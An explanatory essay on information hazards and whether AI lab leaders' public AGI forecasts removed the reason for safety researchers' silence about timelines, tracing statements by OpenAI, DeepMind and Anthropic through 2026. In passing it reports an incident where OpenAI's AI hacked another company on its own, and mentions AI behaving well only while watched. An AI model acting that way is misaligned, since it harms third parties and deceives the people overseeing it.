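# Did AI lab leaders' public statements about AGI end the case for safety researchers' silence?

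## Attention hazard and the case for saying little about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause great harm and how to prevent it, have disagreed for years about how much to say publicly about how near AGI may be. Some said little because they feared that talk of AGI would draw money and rivals into a race to build it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which are all trying to build AGI, have since said publicly that it is coming, and some people conclude that researchers no longer protect anything by staying silent. Whether they are right depends on why the researchers stayed silent, and the reasoning behind that choice owes much to a 2011 philosophy paper in which AI is one example among dozens.

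### AGI, short timelines and the race

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) requires at least human level in every cognitive domain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) covers only most cognitive tasks, but uses the most competent humans as the standard. A system could meet one definition but not the other, so two people who give different dates for AGI may be talking about different systems.

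People who think AGI is likely within a few years have "short timelines". This was a minority view for a long time. In 2020, Levin and Maas wrote that a large proportion of AI researchers expected that AI able to outperform humans in many or all tasks would be within reach in four or five decades.

A race here is a competition between companies or states to reach AGI first, at the expense of caution. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), racing makes an actor less able to exercise caution, carry out the necessary alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), and notice signs of danger. The researchers who kept quiet were worried about this loss of care, and they could want AGI to come slowly even if they regarded it as a great good.

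### How true information can do harm

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables somebody to cause it. In an explainer on the term, the research group Convergence Analysis corrects two common misreadings. The harm can fall on people other than the person who learns the information. And because a hazard is a risk, a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe.

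Bostrom's definition deliberately covers only the harms of true information. The fear of starting a race is somewhat broader, because a forecast that AGI is five years away may be wrong, and a government can act on a mistaken forecast as readily as on a correct one. Levin and Maas give the example of DARPA, the research agency of the US military, which spent about $100 million a year between 1983 and 1993 on what people would now call AGI, having misjudged how close it was.

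Bostrom classifies information hazards partly by the kind of information shared. In a data hazard, the danger lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. In an idea hazard, a general idea is dangerous even without the details. His example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs. Demonstrating that such a bomb is possible also helps developers, since it shows others that an attempt can succeed.

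An attention hazard arises when somebody draws attention to an especially potent possibility that is already "known", perhaps from the open literature. It requires no new data or ideas. Someone who wants to do harm has countless options and must find out which would work best, and public discussion can narrow that search. Bostrom imagines defenders who concentrate their public discussion on viral attacks, which may signal to an adversary that viral weapons are more promising than conventional explosives or chemical weapons. The better the defenders focus on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to the adversary.

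A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a government can seriously investigate only two of forty candidate technologies, and only one of the forty would give it a decisive advantage. If it picks blindly, it has a 5% chance of finding that technology. If experts' public worries narrow the plausible candidates to four, its chance rises to 50%, even though nobody has told it anything about how the technology works.

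All three hazards have counterparts in AI. The code of an advanced system would be a data hazard, and the claim that a particular method will lead to AGI would be an idea hazard. Saying that AGI is near, or that it will matter more than anything else a country could build, is mostly an attention hazard. Keeping technical methods secret and staying quiet about when AGI will arrive therefore guard against different hazards, and a researcher can do one without the other.

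Unlike Bostrom's adversary, who wants to do damage, the investor or minister who hears about AGI usually wants profit, security or national advantage. Attention guides his search just as it guides the adversary's, but the harm comes from the haste with which he and his rivals pursue these goals. Bostrom has a separate category, "development hazard", for risks that come from progress in a field of knowledge without any particular enemy in view, and much of the worry about AGI belongs there.

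### Why "everyone knows already" is a weak defence

Bostrom calls it a mistake to suppose that further discussion of an already public idea can do no further harm, because discussion can raise the idea's salience. People could find a published idea and still not single it out from everything else they could find. Bostrom treats the amount of "buzz" around an idea as one sign of how much can still be gained from it.

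History offers some support. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recounts two cases in which public disapproval or concern unintentionally encouraged others to pursue biological weapons. When the Western powers repudiated these weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that those powers thought them useful, and it developed and used them in the Second World War. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to begin its own programme. But two cases, each described in a clause and resting on other historians' accounts of motive, establish only that the effect can happen. They don't show how often public warnings have had no such effect, or have prevented something.

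Silence can also create an attention hazard. Bostrom writes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable and invest more in understanding it. He cites *Spycatcher*, Peter Wright's "rather dull" book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues make a similar point about late attempts at secrecy, where a loud dispute over whether somebody should have released information also publicises it. How an AI researcher keeps quiet therefore matters. Telling an audience that his views on AGI are too dangerous to share reveals much more than working on something else and never bringing up dates. Bostrom notes that a person can also show restraint without suppressing anything, by putting less effort into discovering and spreading certain kinds of information.

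His typology is not an argument for silence either. It catalogues the ways knowledge can do harm, and he expressly declined to estimate how common or serious those harms are against the benefits of information. He thinks the best response in many cases is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, since ignorance has dangers too and these are often greater. He adds that policies of secrecy have often served special interests.

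Serious academics avoid some topics that attract cranks because they fear seeming flaky. Bostrom also classes this as an information hazard, which he calls a "signaling hazard". AGI was such a topic for a long time, so a researcher who kept quiet about short timelines may have been trying to prevent a race, protect his own reputation, or both, and an observer cannot easily tell which.

### The listener who hears only half

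The text that applied this kind of worry to AI most plainly is *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, which Holden Karnofsky published on his blog, Cold Takes, on January 25, 2023. Karnofsky co-founded and ran GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, as the blog's *About (+highlights)* page notes. He wrote about AGI less often than about "transformative AI," meaning systems that could speed up science and technology so much that the world would soon become unfamiliar.

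He tells a story about how a well-meant conversation goes wrong. A speaker wants a friend to care about the risks of AI and plans to argue that (a) AI could become enormously powerful within our lifetimes, and (b) building it too quickly or carelessly could be dangerous. The friend won't care about (b) until he accepts some version of (a), so the speaker starts with (a). But (a) is much easier to understand, so the friend absorbs it before he absorbs (b). He concludes that the people or countries he likes had better build powerful AI first, and goes off to help them do it as fast as possible.

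The friend in the story has chosen what Karnofsky calls the competition frame over the caution frame. His earlier post, *How to make the best of the most important century?*, introduced both. The competition frame is about who leads, because the government or company that first has transformative AI could make many of the decisions that follow. A rushed transition could also leave everyone worse off, so the caution frame is about how the transition happens. Within that frame, Karnofsky worries most about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue objectives of their own against human interests, and about rival powers with very advanced technology trying to outrun or attack each other.

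The competition and caution frames often recommend opposite actions. People who focus on competition tend to favour speed and an adversarial foreign policy, while those who focus on caution see haste as one of the main things to avoid and want governments to trust each other more. But Karnofsky points out that someone could accept the caution frame and still want one country to hurry now, so that it gains enough of a lead to slow down later. He puts serious weight on both frames and says he does not know which matters more.

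He does expect people to overrate competition by default. Helping the good side beat the bad side stirs people more than helping everybody avoid an impersonal accident, and people are too sure which side is good. Speeding up a favoured lab is also lucrative and exciting, which urging restraint seldom is. Misaligned AI sounds like science fiction, whereas almost anyone can fear falling behind a rival.

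He was particularly worried about people in and around governments, especially in national security. In the 2023 Cold Takes essay he describes governmental culture as "particularly obsessed with staying ahead of other countries" and less interested in dangers that threaten every country at once, such as pandemics. An official in that culture who hears that AI is dangerous may well conclude that his own country has to build it first.

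Levin and Maas had arrived at a similar fear through the theory of state incentives. They compare AGI to the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, projects on which the United States spent about 0.4% of its GDP at the peak. The same share in 2020 would have been about $80 billion a year, when, by their account, no AI lab had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding. In their model, each state repeatedly considers whether it could reach AGI quickly if it spent enough. While the answer is no, states give up little by cooperating. Once the answer is yes, they face a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. A state may also start racing before it is sure AGI is within reach, reasoning that if it can sprint, so can its rival. Its decision depends on how near it believes AGI is, and talk of short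 timelines can change that belief.

Karnofsky's direct evidence for his story is weaker than his reasoning. He says he has seen something like it happen in "multiple significant instances" but that he should not give specific examples, so readers cannot check whether the listeners would have joined the race anyway. His account of government culture is also his own impression.

### Advice on how to speak

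Karnofsky therefore advised against spreading two kinds of message "in isolation". The first is a general message that powerful AI is important and may be imminent. The second is that AI is dangerous, with no explanation of how. He thinks this carries much the same risk as the first, because "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful and important". He also thinks a vague warning could backfire, because people with a poor grasp of the danger may later decide that it has passed and call for full speed ahead.

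He was tempted by the idea of giving up on public communication altogether but rejected it, writing "I think we can do better". He wanted speakers to add the missing message about risk, starting with the point that a misaligned AI could harm the very people who build it, since this gives listeners a reason not to rush. He also wanted them to explain that an AI system might behave well only while people are watching, and that developers should demonstrate safety before they deploy powerful systems. He preferred repeated conversation with people who already listen to the speaker over what he called "viral blasts", and he wanted the audience to be able to defend a reasonable position in a detailed back-and-forth.

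This fits Bostrom's remark, which people who cite him in favour of silence can easily overlook, that where the danger lies in partial information, the best response may be to provide more. Karnofsky's friend has only partial information, and this is clearer if the race he joins is a mistake on its own terms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that it is. They argue that racing would substantially raise catastrophic risks, including nuclear instability, while international cooperation promises most of the benefits at much smaller risk. They also doubt that the winner would dominate the losers completely. If they are right, the friend would change his mind on hearing the rest, but if a state does gain by reaching AGI first, a fuller explanation may not stop it from racing.

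Levin and Maas also favored speaking publicly. They proposed public measures of how close the field is to the point where a state could sprint to AGI, and acknowledged that such measures might be an information hazard. They judged that the benefits likely outweigh this risk, because asking the questions openly seemed safer to them than "state actors groping privately for answers amidst high uncertainty". Karnofsky reached a similar verdict on past efforts to raise awareness. Without them, he imagined, the world might have had more time before dangerous AI arrived, but almost nobody would have been aware of the risks or working on them, which seemed worse to him on balance.

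Even so, he held back, and he recorded how in unusual detail. His earlier series of posts, The Most Important Century, argued that transformative AI might come soon by the standards of the time, with a more than 10% chance by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060. In a footnote to the 2023 essay, he explains that he chose the title partly because he expected a span of a century to excite the readers he wanted more than the people who worried him. He raised misaligned AI in two pieces before he discussed dates, and he closed the series with a piece against being too "action-oriented". He accepted podcast invitations but did not seek them out, because he thought hosts who were already interested would treat the subject in more depth. He does not claim to be sure that he got the trade-offs right.

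Participants in the field's online forums have described others who expected AGI within about fifteen years but often did not say so in public, or said so but were evasive about their arguments, because they feared information hazards. These are insiders' impressions, not counts, so they do not show how many researchers kept quiet or how much they would otherwise have said.

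## The argument in four steps, and who has made it

The already-public argument is that researchers' silence no longer protects anything, because the heads of the AI companies have already spoken publicly about AGI. It has four steps, and each depends on the answer to a different question.

1. Lab leaders, meaning the chief executives, founders and chief scientists of the companies building the most capable AI models, have said publicly that AGI is near or within reach. This depends on what they said, when they said it, and what they meant by AGI.
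2. The investors, rivals and governments whose attention the researchers feared are therefore already paying attention. This depends on who took notice, and on whether they were reacting to the leaders' statements or to products such as ChatGPT.
3. One more voice therefore adds nothing to the hazard. This depends on the marginal effect, which is the difference one more speaker makes given everything already said, and on whether the researcher would reveal anything the leaders had not.
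4. Silence has costs, so researchers should speak. This depends on what listeners can learn from a researcher that they cannot learn from a chief executive, and on whether a more credible warning also speeds up the race.

Step 1 is easy to grant today, but the later steps are harder. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, were openly invoking the arrival of AGI.

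Even if all four steps are true, they only justify speaking about what the leaders have already made public. A promising unpublished method would still be an idea hazard.

### How far the hazard has to fall

The strong version of the argument that silence no longer protects anything is that one more person speaking no longer adds any hazard. The weak version is only that the hazard is now smaller than the benefit of speaking.

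A researcher should speak when the expected benefit of one more public statement is greater than the expected harm it does by drawing people into the race. One who kept quiet out of fear of a race presumably thought the harm was greater. In the strong version of the argument, the expected harm is zero, so any expected benefit is enough to justify speaking. In the weak version, the harm may still be large, as long as the benefit is larger.

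The strong version is true only if no other speaker could push anyone else into the race. A single minister who ignores chief executives, but would fund a national AGI project if a respected scientist persuaded him, would make *h* positive. The strong version also implies that a researcher does no good by repeating that AGI is near, because nobody is left to persuade about when it will arrive. Any benefit has to come from something else he says, such as an explanation of the dangers or a proposal for regulation.

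The weak version requires comparing the harm of publishing with the benefit, and both can change. Suppose a researcher in 2020 put the harm of publishing an essay on short timelines at 10 and the benefit at 4, in arbitrary units. If the leaders' statements have since cut the harm to 3 and left the benefit unchanged, he should publish. But the same statements may have made his essay less informative, and if its benefit has dropped to 2, he should still keep quiet. The benefit can also rise, perhaps because ministers have become more willing to listen. If it rises to 12, he should publish even if the harm is still 10.

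### The dispute over governments in December 2022

The already-public argument has no recognized author. The four steps are a reconstruction, and the link from lab leaders' words to a hazard of zero relies most on reconstruction. Several people have argued for other parts, often without mentioning lab leaders.

In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Siméon Campos advised people who expected AGI before 2030 not to publicise its risks to the general public, in a forum post titled *AGI Timelines in Governance* (simeon_c, 2022). He was 60% confident that this advice suited a world with AGI before 2030 better than one where it came later. Like Karnofsky a month later, he thought it was hard to explain why AI is dangerous without also explaining why it is powerful, so a warning could bring governments into the race sooner.

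But he limited the advice to when governments knew little about AGI. If they were already discussing it, he thought talking about the risk of accidents was probably a good strategy. So an opponent of publicity had accepted much of the reasoning behind the already-public argument. But his condition was about what governments knew, and lab leaders can talk about AGI for a long time before governments know much about it.

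The science fiction writer Karl von Wendt replied that it was far too late for secrecy, though he said his forthcoming novel about AGI risk might bias him. He doubted that public communication would change the behaviour of anyone who could help develop AGI but was not already trying to. He cited Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that the nation leading in AI would rule the world. He also could not see how discussing AGI's risks could do damage if discussing its great potential did not.

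Campos first disputed the facts. He wrote that very few people at an AI industry summit two months earlier had heard of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020. He guessed that developers were spending no more than about $200 million on the largest training runs, while a country like France could put $50 billion into AGI alone. If he was right, attention could still bring in a great deal of money. Another commenter, Haydn Belfield, pointed out that Putin had been encouraging schoolchildren to study science and had said similar things about other technologies. Belfield was more than 90% sure that Putin did not mean AGI.

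Campos also rejected von Wendt's comparison, because he thought talk about AGI's promise did damage too. This is the right reply to step 3. Even if a chief executive adds to the hazard by promising AGI, a researcher may still add to it by warning about AGI. Campos then described how a warning could go wrong. A country might hear that China is building dangerous AGI and decide to build a safe one first, either because it worries more about misuse than about accidents or because it overestimates its own competence.

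Von Wendt had a better point when he said that progress in AI attracts developers and that public discussion of the dangers does not. If he is right, *h* was always small, researchers' silence never protected much, and the lab leaders' statements make little difference. Campos himself thought new products in 2023 might make almost everyone who mattered aware of AGI, so by his own account his advice might not apply for long.

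In a later forum exchange, one participant made a narrower version of the argument. He expected that persuading one more person to work on AI safety would speed up AI much less than it once had, because AGI had become a familiar idea in AI companies and among many machine learning researchers. The reply was that many of those researchers talk about AGI because it has become socially acceptable, while the people who really accelerate the field think for themselves about what advanced AI will look like and lay out a conceptual roadmap that others can follow. Such a roadmap is an idea hazard, and it can remain one long after AGI has become an ordinary topic.

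### From public statements to public attention

Step 2 does not follow from step 1 alone. In December 2021, a year before that dispute, Gooen (2021) observed in *Why don't governments seem to mind* that several technology companies were openly claiming to be working on AGI and that governments hardly reacted. The idea was not obscure, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller in 2014 and Elon Musk and Bill Gates had spoken about the subject. Gooen assumed that officials dismissed the claims as overconfident marketing.

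A commenter compared AGI with other grand corporate plans, such as colonising Mars or replacing national currencies, which governments also seemed to take less seriously than the stakes warranted. Officials who have heard many such promises may give this one no special attention. Another commenter, David Manheim, warned against reading too much into the lack of a public response, since agencies often have no legal power to act on what they notice and outsiders cannot see what they do privately. Gooen's observation is therefore good evidence that public statements do not guarantee public action, but weaker evidence that nobody in government was paying attention. Gooen also thought that government inattention could end quickly.

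Some people close to policymakers think the gap persists. In July 2026 the head of CeSIA, a French think tank, wrote in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that companies' race to build systems more capable than people in every area was an "open secret". Yet he estimated that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers had never seriously discussed catastrophic risk from AI. He counted 40 current members of the US Congress, about 7%, who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI, only 15 mentioned AGI by name.

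His estimate about policymakers comes largely from his own meetings, and he told readers to discount his views because his organisation does this kind of advocacy. The count of submissions reflects what organisations chose to write, and he says many of them censor themselves. But if he is even roughly right, there are many officials whom a researcher could inform. Some might decide to regulate AI and others to race, so an audience that has not yet heard the message raises both *b* and *h*.

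He does consider the objection that advocacy can backfire by making AI policy partisan or locking in bad regulation. He replies that AI policy is already partisan and the current regime is already flawed. This reply resembles step 3 applied to a different harm, and it has the same weakness, because a partisan policy debate can become more partisan.

### The leaders' words as a reason to speak

Some advocates do cite lab leaders directly, but as a reason not to delay speaking out. The clearest case is Soares's *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares notes that the heads of AI labs say AIs could outperform human researchers within one to four years. He hopes they are wrong, but neither he nor policymakers know that they are. He concludes by asking, "If the alarm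 is not sounded now, then when?"

This supports step 4. If the forecasts are right, a researcher who waits five years may warn people too late. It does not show that the warning is harmless, and Soares was mainly answering a different group, people who worry about superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) but talk publicly about job losses or bioterrorism because those subjects sound more respectable.

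The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, where both men work, had already shifted its main priorities to policy and public communication during 2023. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) explained that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and that the public and policymakers had been more receptive than it expected to arguments about extinction. The range of respectable opinion had also shifted, which MIRI credited partly to a one-sentence statement on extinction risk signed by the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

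So the leaders' words influenced MIRI's decision, but mainly by raising *b*. The statement MIRI cited was also about the danger of AI and did not mention how soon AGI might arrive. MIRI had not been waiting for an attention hazard to disappear, either. By its own account, it had previously focused on technical research and the people who might do it, because it had more hope of a technical solution than of an international agreement. MIRI's decision is therefore good evidence for the weak version's conclusion but very little for the strong version.

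Other people stayed out of public debate for reasons that the already-public argument does not address. In the forum discussion *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), one participant said that the field had been tiny, that many of its technical researchers were not especially good at talking to people, and that the public cared far more about the economy and health care. Another wrote that the field's thinkers had little faith in wider public discussion and sometimes discouraged outreach. A third had held back a finished paper for months so that it would come out after GPT-4, when he expected it to get more attention. Chief executives' statements about AGI would not have removed that reason for waiting.

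### Arguments for openness that do not depend on the leaders

In February 2023, employees of an AI safety company argued for openness on grounds that would hold even if no lab leader had ever mentioned AGI. They said silence benefits people who mislead others by privately telling them what they want to hear. A manager could tell safety researchers that he wants to slow down and tell investors that he wants to speed up, and each group would believe him until the two talked to each other. Open communication favours people who are consistent, even if they are not correct or honest. The employees therefore urged readers to ask people at AI companies whether they wanted to race towards AGI and how they planned to make it safe, and to share the answers.

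They wanted people to be open about their positions and plans but to withhold ideas that could help someone build AGI. For example, they said that AGI could well arrive within five years and invited anyone who still saw a major technical obstacle to say so, but asked them not to name it.

Others in the field objected that people were making urgent decisions based on short timelines while people were being advised not to share the evidence. Colleagues had to change their plans because of a conclusion they could not check. A chief executive who announces that AGI is near does not solve this problem, since he may give no better reasons than the silent researchers did.

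AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* concerns secrecy inside AI companies. It recommends that the public know what the latest systems can do and be able to criticise the people making the decisions, and that outside scientists be able to do alignment research on the newest models, partly because secrecy could help a few people seize power. It would still keep model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, away from terrorists. General forecasts from lab leaders would not satisfy these recommendations, because they do not let outsiders examine the systems.

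Soares also thinks people notice when advocates argue for something other than what really worries them, and trust them less afterwards. This was as true in 2015 as it is now, so anyone who finds these arguments convincing had a reason to speak before the lab leaders did. But they had to weigh that reason against an attention hazard that nobody could yet claim had gone away.

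## What the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said about AGI

A lab leader who talks about AGI may be making any of four separate claims: that it would matter enormously, that it is possible, that it is near, or that their company knows how to build it. A physicist can think fusion power is important and possible without expecting a working plant in their lifetime, and a company can know how to build something but lack the funding to do it.

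The claims also create different hazards. A speech about AGI's importance gives a state a motive to race, but in Levin and Maas's model a sprint looks worthwhile only if AGI seems near or somebody seems to have a workable method. The argument that the information was already public therefore holds only if leaders had said one of those two things, not just promised to build AGI for the good of humanity.

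### What the founders said before 2023

Shane Legg gave a date for AGI long before most of today's leaders did. He founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, four years before Google bought it. At the end of 2011, he left his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged on his personal blog. The forecast was a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, barring something like a nuclear war. The distribution has a long tail of late dates, so the most likely year is earlier than the mean.

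That average was then about sixteen years away. According to their colleagues, some safety researchers expected AGI within about fifteen years and often did not say so. Legg had published much the same forecast on his blog, but his company was a small start-up at the time, and a forecast on a personal blog is easy to overlook.

OpenAI's founders were vaguer when they announced the company on December 11, 2015, writing that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. In *Reflections*, his January 2025 blog post, Altman recalled that they had started it "because we believed that AGI was possible". In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), he described the project as "crazy, unlikely, and unprecedented". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports him saying that a decade ago superintelligence felt like a distant dream that he and his colleagues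 discussed over lunch. By the end of 2015, the founders of two leading labs had said publicly that AGI was possible and important, but only Legg had predicted a year for it.

### OpenAI's post of February 2023

OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond* on February 24, 2023, less than three months after it released ChatGPT. The post might be taken for a lab leader's announcement of AGI, but in it OpenAI committed to almost nothing on timing. OpenAI wrote that "AGI could happen soon or far in the future" and that its current progress "could hit a wall". It defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without specifying which humans or which tasks.

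In the post, OpenAI described four scenarios, in which AGI arrives either soon or late and AI then improves either slowly or quickly (a slow or fast "takeoff"). Many at the company thought the safest combination was an early arrival and a slow takeoff. They expected an early arrival to make coordination easier and to leave less of a "compute overhang", a stock of computing hardware that would let AI improve abruptly once somebody found the right method. A slow takeoff would then leave more time to solve safety problems by experiment.

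Altman repeated the idea a month later in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. According to *What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?*, a forum commentary with excerpts, he called this combination "the most likely good world" and said OpenAI had optimised itself to have the most impact there. A careful listener could infer that OpenAI took short timelines seriously, but not that it thought them likely. A company can prepare for AGI to arrive early because its work would matter most in that case, even if it thinks a late arrival is more likely. The earlier post's remark about growing more cautious as systems "get closer to AGI" doesn't indicate a timeline either, since any progress brings AGI closer.

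OpenAI was much firmer about the stakes. It called the transition to a world with superintelligence perhaps "the most important—and hopeful, and scary—project in human history", and warned that a misaligned superintelligent AGI could do grievous harm. It also listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of releasing its systems. OpenAI therefore gave readers both halves of the message that Karnofsky wanted speakers to keep together. It thanked him and Soares, among others, for reviewing drafts, but did not say in the acknowledgement what either of them advised.

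In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander complained that OpenAI had been too vague about the future, promising caution at "some indefinite point". He compared OpenAI's post to an oil company's promise to act responsibly once climate change becomes a real threat. He also examined a clause in OpenAI's charter that commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and to start helping it. The clause does not claim that AGI is near. Its example of a trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and Alexander asked who would estimate that chance and who would decide what counted as AGI.

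In early 2023, the public could already find a forecast from outside the labs that was more alarming than anything in OpenAI's post. Alexander reports that Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had brought its estimate for superintelligence forward from 2043 to 2031 in about a year, a change he thought too large.

### Forecasts with dates in 2023

Over the next three months, the leaders made their own claims about how soon AGI might arrive. In March 2023 Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded two years earlier, published *Core Views on AI Safety*. The company wrote that AI might have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and that this could begin soon, "perhaps in the coming decade".

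Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, went further in May, when he said at a *Wall Street Journal* event that AI with human-level cognitive abilities could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away". Later that month Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that it was "conceivable" that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. "Conceivable" is a weak word, and they may have chosen it for that reason, but they still gave a timeframe for something like AGI, which OpenAI had declined to do in February.

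Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a shorter estimate that August on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He thought that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person to someone who talked to it for about an hour. This is a much lower bar than doing most people's jobs, and he distinguished it from AI that would transform the economy or endanger humanity. On the same podcast in October, Legg put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%.

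Legg's forecast barely changed between 2011 and 2023, but in that time AGI went from being about 17 years away to five years away by his estimate. A leader who keeps predicting the same date will eventually be saying that AGI is near, even without having learned or disclosed anything new.

### How a possible date became an expected one

Amodei dislikes the term AGI because he considers it imprecise and too associated with science fiction. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, he wrote instead about "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work on its own for hours, days or weeks, and running as millions of copies. He thought it "could come as early as 2026" but that it might take much longer. The essay is mainly about the good such systems could do, and he set timing aside after a few sentences.

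In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House recommendations for the government's AI plan. In its announcement, the company cited Amodei's essay but dropped his qualification, stating that it *expected* powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The earliest plausible date in the essay had become the company's forecast. Pillay (2025) had already written in January that Amodei and Elon Musk had predicted that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2026.

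Hassabis's estimate did not shorten in the same way. In March 2025 he told reporters that AGI would begin to emerge over the next five to ten years, and he defined it as a system with all the complicated capabilities humans have. Almost two years earlier, he had said "a few years, maybe within a decade". His definition is stricter than Amodei's in one respect, because a system could outdo Nobel laureates in biology and mathematics and still lack some ability that most people have. This explains part of the gap between their dates.

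### Altman's claim to know how

In September 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Two thousand days from then would be early 2030, and three thousand would be late 2032. In December, he told a *New York Times* conference that AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think" and would "matter much less", according to The Verge. He now expected the world to carry on in much the same way after AGI, with superintelligence arriving much later.

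Altman made the strongest claim in January 2025, when he wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He added that the company was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. Less than two years earlier, OpenAI had warned that its progress might stall.

Altman did not spell out the traditional understanding of AGI. TIME reported that OpenAI had historically defined it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable ...". He was claiming a great deal if he meant that definition, but it is hard to tell how much he was claiming if he meant the looser "generally smarter than humans" of 2023. Al-Sibai, in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*, read his statement as a new pitch that OpenAI had not built AGI but knew how to.

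Altman also gave no date for AGI. His only dated prediction in the post was that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. A company can know a method and still lack the hardware or the money, and Altman remarked in the same post that OpenAI had once had no idea how much capital it would need. His statement was new because it was a chief executive's assurance that the remaining problem was one of execution. Slashdot's *OpenAI Now Knows How To Build AGI, Says Altman* instead called it a significant shift because major AI companies "rarely provide concrete timelines for AGI", but Altman gave none, and the leaders of DeepMind and Anthropic had already given several.

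Altman's assurance resembles Bostrom's example of demonstrating that a bomb is possible, but it is a poor substitute for a demonstration because rivals had only his word. Many people also took him to be claiming more than he had written. Fortune reported that, within two weeks, rumours that OpenAI had already achieved AGI were spreading among AI enthusiasts, some of whom saw hints in employees' posts. Altman told them to cut their expectations "100x".

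Altman's later statements that year did not consistently build on the claim. In August 2025 he told CNBC that AGI was not a very useful term. In September he expected "extraordinarily capable models" by 2030, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), whose headline said that rival AI billionaires expected them sooner. In December, in OpenAI's tenth-anniversary post, he wrote that "it now looks like we have a shot to succeed at our mission". This may not be a retreat, because the mission includes making AGI benefit everyone, which is harder than building it. But an official who followed only Altman's statements through 2025 would have struggled to tell whether AGI was getting closer.

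### Claims that AGI has arrived

During 2026 OpenAI's leaders began to speak of AGI as near. That spring Brockman told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the company had settled the debate about how far text models could go: "it is going to go to AGI". Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, reports that OpenAI had dropped video generation partly because of this belief. Brockman's remark is an idea hazard because, unlike a forecast, it names an approach, and OpenAI had backed that approach by giving up other uses of its computing power. However, text models were already the industry's main bet, so the remark confirmed a familiar idea and gave rivals little new guidance.

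In July Altman claimed that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The term usually means the point when AI surpasses humans and change becomes too fast to predict. He made the claim days after the disclosure that OpenAI's AI had hacked another company on its own. An expert whom Quiroz-Gutierrez consulted disputed that the breach proved the singularity had arrived.

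The following month Altman again spoke of AGI as still to come, telling TIME that OpenAI would have a system he would call AGI before the end of 2026. Mark Chen, who leads the company's research, estimated that it was about 80% of the way there. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) points out that no scale exists for measuring such a percentage. Altman also hoped that the coming Astra models would be the first to invent new things in a significant way, an ability he regarded as especially close to what he meant by AGI. This differs from OpenAI's older definition, which is about outperforming people at most paid work, because few paid jobs consist of inventing things.

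OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3. At the briefing, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" but did not define AGI, calling it a "gray, fuzzy thing". When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that Brockman was treating AGI as a marketing term.

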